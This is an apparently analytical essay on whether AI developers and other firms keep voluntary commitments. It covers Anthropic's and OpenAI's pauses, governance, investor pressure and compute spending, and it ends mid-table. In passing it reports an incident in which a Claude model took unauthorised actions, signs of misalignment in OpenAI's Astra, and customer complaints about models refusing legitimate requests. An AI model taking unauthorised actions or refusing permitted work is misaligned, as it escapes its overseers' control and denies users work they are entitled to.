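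Anthropic also seems to have had a lead it could use to hold Mythos back. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding flaws was less clear. By mid-August, OpenAI could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI had therefore reached a comparable level of concern about its own model within about four months, and Anthropic had held Mythos back for roughly two of them.

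This episode fits the idea that a lead makes restraint easier, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have waited if OpenAI had been about to release an equally capable model.

After the release, customers complained about the new models' cost, data-sharing rules and refusals of legitimate requests. At the start of September, Anthropic released updated versions meant to address these complaints, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Blocking fewer harmless requests need not make a model more dangerous. But a company that releases a model on time can still give up some of its caution later, through changes that outsiders find harder to judge than a release date.

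### The pauses of summer 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* pointed out that both companies had released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to sell shares in the same fortnight as their warnings.

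OpenAI was the first to announce a delay that summer, slowing the release of Astra in August because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Altman suggested that Astra was also showing signs of misalignment, meaning that it acted against its intended goals. Anthropic had just said that its own most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted the reversal, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly and initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

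Anthropic then disclosed its own pause, which also slowed work without stopping it entirely. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

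In both cases, known dangers or actual incidents would have given even a purely commercial developer a reason to be careful. A model that breaks into other companies' systems can bring lawsuits and drive customers away.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

A developer can also withhold a model from the public and keep using it. The August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that Anthropic had no plans to sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used it heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, multi-step tasks and generating data. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many experimental models it trains without intending to release, so withholding it was not a sacrifice, but the example does show how a company can withhold a model without falling behind.

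In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. In September, an Anthropic researcher had said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026).

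Using a model only internally would protect the public from some misuse, but it would do little about a model that deceives its own developers or helps train a dangerous successor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

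A company with enough money to forgo the sales could also withhold its best model from customers and use it internally to pull further ahead. It would look restrained to customers while speeding up the AI race that worries many of its own staff.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic's October prospectus gave investors little reason to expect the company to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but otherwise planned to pace its development only if the whole industry did.

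On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January. He wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow.

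Some press accounts described this as a six-week release delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had separately postponed the general release of some new models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its employees' use of another model.

The training delay is the better test because it reduces the developer's lead as well as its revenue. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the American developers are to each other. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay put about half of it at risk.

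However, outsiders can't be sure Anthropic gave up that much. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished this stage for one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another thought the sacrifice was real, because Anthropic was also moving researchers from building models to safety work. That reader also believed OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn, in which case Anthropic may have lost little ground to OpenAI.

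The staff transfers are easier to take as a sign of seriousness. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It also reports that Amodei wants the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, which is less than a quarter of the delay it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

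Amodei still opposes a general halt to AI development. But he wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That statement has no exception for what rivals do, so in that respect it is broader than anything in the company's formal policy. However, it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they would have to conclude that AI can't be built safely while running a company whose value depends on the belief that it can.

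Anthropic has publicly reported more pauses in the nine months since it dropped its promise than in the two and a half years when the promise was in force. This suggests that the company was still willing to hold back after it changed the policy, and that a written commitment is a poor guide to how often a company will show restraint. None of these pauses lasted long enough for Anthropic to lose its place at the frontier, which is the risk it gave as its reason for withdrawing the promise.

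### Two decisions in February 2026

Anthropic published its rewritten policy on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Two days later, Amodei refused to give up the company's two limits on military use. The company kept one commitment and dropped another in the same week, with the same leaders, cash and rivals, so neither spare resources nor market power can explain the difference.

Based on the immediate costs, most people would have predicted the opposite. Hegseth was threatening penalties that Anthropic later estimated could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. The promise to pause cost nothing at the time, and no customer or official had publicly demanded that Anthropic drop it.

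The two commitments put different things at risk. Refusing the Pentagon would certainly lose Anthropic a small contract and might do it much greater harm, but the company could go on developing models. Honouring a long pause would almost certainly make it fall behind. Its leaders may have been willing to risk revenue but not to accept a near-certain loss of position. The distinction isn't perfect, because Hegseth's threat to cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon's partners also endangered its computing supply.

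The military limits were also easier to define. Everyone knew what the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to sign, and when. The promise to pause depended on thresholds that Anthropic said it could no longer measure with confidence. A company can abandon a vague promise gradually, without a single moment when staff or customers would notice.

Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone was that others would carry on without it. That was also true of the Pentagon's work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) observed that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in. Anthropic treated this as a reason to drop the pause but did not let it decide the military question.

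This has a reasonable defence. Someone can refuse to take part in mass surveillance because taking part is wrong, even if the surveillance happens anyway. A pause is meant to make the world safer, so it matters whether it would work. On that view Anthropic was consistent, because its leaders regard some uses of AI as wrong in themselves and building more powerful models as a risk to be managed. The employees who told Mills that training should stop might not accept that distinction.

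## Investor pressure at OpenAI and Anthropic

Investors had no vote on either of Anthropic's decisions in February 2026. OpenAI's investors also had no vote when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, yet he was back within five days. Investors can pressure a company without voting, by supplying or withholding things it needs, so voting rules alone don't determine how free its leaders are to give up revenue.

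### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take outside investment but limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI told investors it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI became enormously successful. Until then, investors had the same reasons to want growth as other shareholders. The more important protection was that the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and investors could not remove the directors. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no board seat.

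### The November 2023 board crisis

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft found out minutes before the public did.

Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was then preparing to buy OpenAI employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Three days later, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new AI team, and was ready to hire the rest of the staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. By the night of 21 November, the directors had agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

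Microsoft could not overrule OpenAI's directors, but it could hire the company's employees and supply the computing they needed. The board could have kept legal control, but perhaps of an almost empty company. The share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, though nobody can tell how many would have signed without it. The board had barely explained its decision, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, later said employees had come to believe the company would be destroyed if he did not return.

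A law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development, so his reinstatement was not a case of investors overturning an ethical refusal. But a board that tried to stop a profitable model against its staff's wishes could face the same pressure, and OpenAI's experience suggests the board would lose.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

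In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Computing power was scarce, but OpenAI promised the team 20% of what it had secured to date, over four years.

The promise was less generous than it sounded, because it was based on OpenAI's computing power in July 2023. If the total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. OpenAI also didn't specify how it would spread the computing over the four years, so it could have supplied very little in the first three and still claimed to be on schedule.

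Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20%. People familiar with its work said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and said publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its work into other research groups.

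No public evidence shows that investors asked OpenAI to withhold the chips it had promised the team. They would have had little need to, because every chip the team used was one that OpenAI could not use to serve customers or train its next product. OpenAI was raising more money than ever, but chips were still in short supply throughout the company.

### What OpenAI's investors made conditional

Investors made explicit demands about the profit cap. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, the new investors could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, which could shrink to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

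OpenAI's first restructuring plan, announced in December 2024, would have given the nonprofit a large shareholding but ended its control. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit, had the power to challenge the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. It completed the restructuring that October on terms both attorneys general had accepted.

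| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Everything above the caps | About 26% of the shares, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
| Choice of directors | The nonprofit's board ran the whole group | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
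| Safety decisions | No separate rule | Directors may consider only the mission, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release |

Investors got rid of OpenAI's profit cap but not the nonprofit's legal control, and SoftBank still paid in full. They apparently cared much more about their share of the profits than about who appointed the directors. They may also have doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers against them, since nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board.

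The new limits could still change. OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public in 2027. A legal scholar told Fortune (2026) that if the structure prevented a listing at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to keep votes from outside investors. It divides its shares into five classes in the October 2026 prospectus.

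| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
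| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares. Together they own about a tenth of the company, far less than their share of the votes. Issuing more stock can't dilute the Class F share. The public's votes count in only two cases. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share follows the way the public's votes split. If fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days, the share lapses.

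The Trust's four current trustees come from global health, national security, central banking and physics. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) notes that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it acts mainly through the directors it picks. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The business ethicist Ewan Kingston dates the Trust's majority on Anthropic's board to 14 April 2026, nearly two months after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty by October. That left the Trust's appointees with three of six votes, and under the rules at the time the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties.

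Who can overrule the Trust has also changed. When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter it without the trustees' consent. Outsiders never learned the exact threshold because the trust agreement is not public. Mowshowitz reads the new structure as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the Trust together. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

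This protects the Trust better from outside investors than from Anthropic's staff. Employees' special shares carry no right to profits, but many employees also own ordinary shares, which the listing allows them to start selling. If the Trust's directors wanted to stop a profitable model and the founders disagreed, the employees with the deciding votes could have a lot of money at stake. OpenAI's employees also had money at stake in November 2023, but they had no votes, so they had to threaten to leave.

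Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N stock in Anthropic. According to Kahn, Anthropic has also pledged at least $389.9 billion in total to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI for computing. Microsoft influenced OpenAI in 2023 without votes or a board seat, and Anthropic's suppliers don't need them to influence Anthropic. But suppliers that have been promised that much money have a strong interest in keeping Anthropic in business.

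### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments in late 2026 ranged from $441 billion to $901 billion, although all of them came from the company's own filings. Several came from the October prospectus, including the figure in the title of Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The highest came from the prospectus as amended on 10 November, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) summarises.

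| Billions of dollars | Reported by | What the figure covers |
|---:|---|---|
| 441 | Tully | The part of seven large contracts that Anthropic can't cancel |
| 475 | Kahn | Minimum future purchases of cloud computing from major partners |
| 567 | Forlini | An upper figure for planned computing spending |
| 630 | Tully | The full value of the seven contracts, including some equipment leases |
| 750 | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus leases of computing chips, at most |
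| 800 | Mowshowitz | Computing commitments, roughly |
| 900.9 | EconoTimes | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing |

The figures differ mostly because they count different obligations. The lower ones exclude leases or contracts Anthropic could cancel, while the highest includes every purchase and lease obligation. New contracts explain little of the gap, because the comparable total in an earlier filing was already $895.4 billion.

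The amended filing is the most useful for measuring slack because it gives dates. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The yearly amounts below assume that the larger figure includes the smaller.

| Period | Billions of dollars | Average per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
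| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

### When a cash pile isn't slack

Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, by Mowshowitz's count. The November sale raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic (2026) said it was selling about 956 million of the 980 million shares at $83 each, and existing shareholders were selling the rest. Anthropic's proceeds were about $79.4 billion before fees, which brings its cash to about $210 billion. That total excludes a separate $26 billion placement that EconoTimes said the company was planning.

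That is enough to pay the next 12 months' commitments almost three times over. If Anthropic's sales only just covered its costs other than computing, such as salaries, it would still have about $140 billion in October 2027. Spending $117 billion a year on computing would use that up in late 2028.

To meet its commitments through 2030 without raising more money, Anthropic would need another $241 billion from sales after all costs except computing, or about $57 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $68 billion a year. At that pace, it would have to keep 84 cents of every dollar of revenue after those costs. A company might manage this easily while growing fast, but not if its sales had stopped growing.

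Anthropic's customers have committed to very little future spending compared with what Anthropic itself owes. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that paid by usage. Kahn reports that at the end of June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, which is 15% of what it owes for just the year starting that autumn. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

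Anthropic can absorb large losses over one year. Losing $5 billion of revenue to an angry customer would use up about 2% of its cash. Over four years, it can absorb such losses only if growth continues, so a refusal that costs a fixed sum is much easier to afford than one that lowers the growth rate. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. If a refusal reduced that revenue by a tenth, the loss in 2030 alone would be $35 billion to $45 billion.

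Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten. If the company has kept to that, it will have money to spare in most scenarios. But a serious dispute with a government could push it into one of the few where it doesn't.

The commitments also limit what Anthropic can cut. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. A company that rented chips by the month could stop most of that spending if it decided to slow down. Anthropic is locked into part of it by long contracts, so it could move the chips to safety research or to serving customers, but it would still owe the money.

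### A loss on paper and cash in the bank

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). But Tully found that in the first half of the year, the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used.

The convertible notes account for most of the gap. In a simplified case, an investor lends a company $10 million in return for notes that will become one million shares, worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $50, the notes are worth $50 million. Accounting rules can then require the company to record a $40 million loss because it owes the noteholder more, even though no money has left the company. When the notes become shares, the debt disappears and the other shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the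 business.

Anthropic's loss was large mainly because investors thought the company was worth much more than before. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that the lack of profit under standard accounting suggests limited resources for paying the company's $6.2 billion of debt. That inference seems wrong for a loss of this kind, since Anthropic has many times the debt in cash.

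The positive cash flow can mislead in the other direction, because most of the bill will come later, as Anthropic meets its spending commitments. Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital items in the half-year, which left about $3.45 billion of free cash flow. It could spend so little because it rented data centres and chips that other companies had bought. It has now begun to buy some of the equipment itself.

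### What investors knew when they bought

Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it was a public benefit corporation, so its directors can choose a less profitable course without breaking a promise to shareholders. A section of Mowshowitz's commentary is titled "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits".

Anthropic had already given 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, to its own Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price they were worth $70 billion, many times the value of any customer it has refused. But the gift doesn't slow the company's growth, and investors knew about it before they decided what to pay.

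The warnings about politics were blunter. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the filing's list of possible consequences of the company's public positions, including investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble getting visas for staff. Anthropic told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue.

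Anthropic also warned that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. Customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how likely the risks are, but anyone who bought the shares could not claim to have been unaware of the dispute.

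In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because it was a public benefit corporation. If they did, other buyers made up for it. Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each and then sold 980 million at $83. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, 17% above the offer price, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

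The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion, below the anticipated valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that Tully cited in October. The shortfall may have had nothing to do with Anthropic's principles, since investors were worried about an AI bubble and the head of Nvidia had just lost his job. No one can tell how much higher the price would have been if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's contract.

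Founder control doesn't seem to deter technology investors. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class fell slightly behind. Unequal votes probably didn't cause the difference, since the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them.

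### Do investors punish refusals?

Anthropic's investors have given it more money and fewer restrictions since it refused the Pentagon. In September the company asked existing shareholders to give the founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, and the prospectus included the structure a month later. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that the extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Investors angry about the refusal had reason to object to that.

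Some shareholders also helped Anthropic in court. Microsoft, which had agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in the company, filed a brief supporting it against the Pentagon. The trade group CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, also filed one. These companies were protecting themselves as well as their investment, because all three sell to the government and a rule that let the Pentagon blacklist a supplier for insisting on its own terms could also apply to them. Their support shows that they opposed the punishment, but it doesn't show that they would have refused the contract.

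Unilever, which overrode Ben & Jerry's refusal after investors sold its shares, was a mature, slow-growing company, whereas Anthropic's revenue was more than 12 times what it had been a year earlier. This fits the idea that investors tolerate refusals while growth is fast. But the companies' shareholders also differed in other ways, since many of those who turned against Unilever were public pension funds acting under state laws, while Anthropic's investors knew they were backing a company that emphasized its principles.

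OpenAI fits that account less well. It was growing very fast in 2024 and 2025, yet its investors made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a change to its structure. The difference may be how much investors stood to lose. Anthropic lost a minor contract by refusing the Pentagon, and even the feared retaliation looked small beside the growth investors expected. OpenAI's cap on returns could have denied its investors the largest gains they could hope for.

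On this evidence, investors don't punish refusals as such. They have tolerated decisions that cost some revenue, but even with fast growth they resisted OpenAI's cap on how much they could ultimately earn. They would see a long pause in developing new models as much more like that cap than like a lost contract.

Investors have not yet had to react to a refusal by a company in trouble. Anthropic's growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, which is still more than most companies grow in a year. Prediction markets' estimates of its value fell by about 4% when the figure came out, according to Mowshowitz.

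If growth stopped, investors could pressure Anthropic even without votes, because it would need their money. To raise the missing $241 billion at the offer price, Anthropic would have to sell new shares equal to about 17% of its existing shares. At half that price, the figure would be 34%, and the founders and employees would bear much of the dilution.

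## What predicted which commitments held

Of the 14 commitments below, six still held by early December 2026, seven had ended and Axon's was in doubt. Investors helped to end OpenAI's cap on returns and Ben & Jerry's refusal to sell in the West Bank. The other five ended without any known demand from investors.

Cash and market position date from when the promise came under pressure or, if it never did, from when the company made it. Wording counts as precise if an outsider could tell whether the company had broken the promise. One-off decisions, such as Google's exit from Project Maven and Anthropic's temporary withholding of Mythos, are excluded because they left no promise to keep. The percentages for Anthropic use its 2025 revenue, which Sacra gives as $4.585 billion.

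| Decision | Cash | Market position | Who could undo it | Revenue given up, as a share of sales | Risk of retaliation | Wording | Still held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVS: no tobacco (2014) | Ample | Second-largest drugstore chain | Its own board | 1.6% | Low | Precise | Yes |
| Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance (2018) | Ample | Behind Amazon and Microsoft in government cloud | Its own leaders | Under 1% | Low | Vague | No (2025) |
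| Axon: no face matching on body cameras (2019) | Thin, later ample | Dominant | Its own leaders | No existing sales | Low | Vague | In doubt |
| OpenAI: cap on investors' returns (2019) | Heavy losses | Leader in consumer chatbots | Its board, under pressure from investors | None, but it limited funding | High | Precise | No (2025) |
| IBM: no general-purpose face recognition (2020) | Ample | Minor seller | Its own leaders | Near zero | Low | Fairly precise | Yes |
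| Amazon: no face recognition for police (2020) | Ample | Largest cloud company | Its own leaders | Near zero | Low | Precise | Yes |
| Microsoft: no face recognition for US police (2020) | Ample | Second-largest cloud company | Its own leaders | No existing sales | Low | Precise | Yes |
| Ben & Jerry's: no sales in the West Bank (2021) | Ample, through Unilever | One of several big brands | Unilever | Tiny for Unilever | High | Precise | No (2022) |
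| OpenAI: no military uses (until 2024) | Reliant on investors | Leader in consumer chatbots | Its own leaders | Unknown | Low | Fairly precise | No (2024) |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing for a safety team (2023) | Reliant on investors | Leader in consumer chatbots | Its own leaders | None, but it used scarce chips | Low | Vague | No (2024) |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards aren't ready (2023) | $30 billion just raised | A few months ahead at most | Its own leaders | None yet | Low | Vague | No (2026) |
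| Anthropic: no Gulf state money (2024) | Needed capital | One of several leaders | Its own leaders | None, but it limited funding | Low | Unwritten | No (2025) |
| Anthropic: no Chinese-owned customers (2025) | $13 billion just raised | One of several leaders | Its own leaders | 7% to 15% | Low | Precise | Yes |
| Anthropic: two limits on military use (2026) | $30 billion just raised | One of several leaders | Its own leaders | 2%, before retaliation | Very high | Precise | Yes |

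### Cash

Companies with ample cash kept four of their six commitments, while Anthropic and OpenAI, which still needed to raise money, kept two of seven. Some cases fit this pattern well. Microsoft, which was rich, kept its promise on face recognition, and Amazon also kept its promise. Anthropic gave up its objection to Gulf money when it needed capital, and OpenAI removed its cap on returns in a year of heavy losses. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion.

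But three of the four promises that rich companies kept concerned face recognition and cost almost nothing. Without those three, the rich companies kept one of three promises and the other companies kept two of seven, nearly the same rate.

In other pairs, money did not predict which commitment held. Google dropped its weapons pledge when it had about $96 billion in cash, while Anthropic has kept its rule on Chinese-owned customers with far less. CVS and Unilever both had plenty of money, but only CVS's refusal lasted. In the same week, and with the same finances, Anthropic kept its military limits but dropped its promise to pause.

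Profit was no better than cash at predicting which commitments held. Anthropic refused the Pentagon in the first quarter of 2026. It expected its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Much of the academic research uses past profit to measure slack, and by that measure Anthropic would not have seemed likely to refuse.

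### Market position

Market position predicts even less. Axon is the only clearly dominant company here, but it is now testing what it promised not to sell. Because of ChatGPT, OpenAI has the best claim to dominance of any AI developer, but it dropped all three of its commitments.

The evidence for the dominance argument is weak. Its best support is that Amazon, the largest cloud company, kept its moratorium on police face recognition, while Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it was at most a few months ahead of its competitors. But Amazon's lead in cloud computing didn't give it much control over the market for police face recognition. Microsoft made the firmest face recognition promise while it was second in the cloud market, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms the day before OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

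A capability lead probably does matter for pauses, as Anthropic's current policy implies, but nothing comparable links a lead to turning away customers.

### Who was in control

Control over the decision explains the contrast between CVS, whose own board made the decision, and Ben & Jerry's, whose owner could override it. It is also consistent with what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI dropped its cap on returns after investors made billions of dollars conditional on a restructuring. Anthropic kept its military limits, and its investors are not known to have attached any condition to them.

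Google and Anthropic are exceptions to this pattern. Google dropped its pledge even though its founders held most of the votes. Anthropic's promise to pause also failed, and no investor could have voted it down. In five of the seven failures, the company's own leaders ended the commitment, and keeping investors out of the decision does not prevent that.

No one else could stop those leaders either. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated AI developers' voluntary commitments "failing" on accountability because no outside body could demand an explanation or impose a penalty when a company revised them. US regulation of AI medical devices rated "strong" by the same criteria. These are one analyst's judgements, but the contrast is clear because the regulator can order a recall.

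### Low cost and precise wording

In these cases, the cost of a commitment did not reliably predict whether the company kept it. The three face recognition promises cost little and were kept, but Anthropic has also kept its rule on Chinese-owned customers, the refusal that cost the largest share of sales. Google and Unilever abandoned commitments worth less than 1% of their sales.

Companies sometimes fail to keep even a promise to publish a document. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Promises that are easy to keep seem to hold only while there is no strong pressure to break them.

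Wording separates the promises that held from those that failed much more clearly. All six promises that held were precise or fairly precise, and none of the five vague or unwritten ones survived intact. Three precise promises also failed. Outsiders had strong power over the company in two of those cases, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI's cap, but OpenAI's own leaders dropped the third promise, a ban on military uses.

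This result needs some caution because a promise can easily seem vague once you know the company has abandoned it. Companies may also write more clearly when they intend to keep a promise, in which case clearer wording would not have saved the others. Some vague promises might also be broken without anyone noticing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, with a median score of about 18%, and found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether the companies had kept them.

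### Staff and the race

Staff backing is harder to judge, because little is known about it in most of these cases. Google gave up Maven when thousands of employees protested, but went ahead with classified work in 2026 when fewer did. At OpenAI, the safety team's leaders resigned without getting the computing power their team had been promised, while a threat of mass resignation brought Altman back. Employees seem to have influence when a large number might leave, but they don't always use it in favour of restraint.

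The best predictor of which commitments failed is whether leaders thought keeping them would make the company fall behind its competitors. Four commitments clearly carried that risk, and the companies abandoned all of them: Anthropic's promise to pause, its objection to Gulf money, OpenAI's cap on returns, and OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety. Leaving Axon aside, companies kept six of the other nine.

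This explanation also distinguishes between Anthropic's two decisions of February 2026, which cash, market position and control can't do. But three of the four promises were also vague or unwritten, so the two explanations overlap. All four came from two companies, and leaders who abandon a promise have an obvious reason to blame competition.

The Pentagon refusal is harder to explain because it also put Anthropic's competitive position at risk. But that loss was much less certain than the loss Anthropic would have suffered from a long pause.

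### The White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments with the White House on matters such as testing models for dangers and protecting model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

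| Group | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---:|
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% | 74% |
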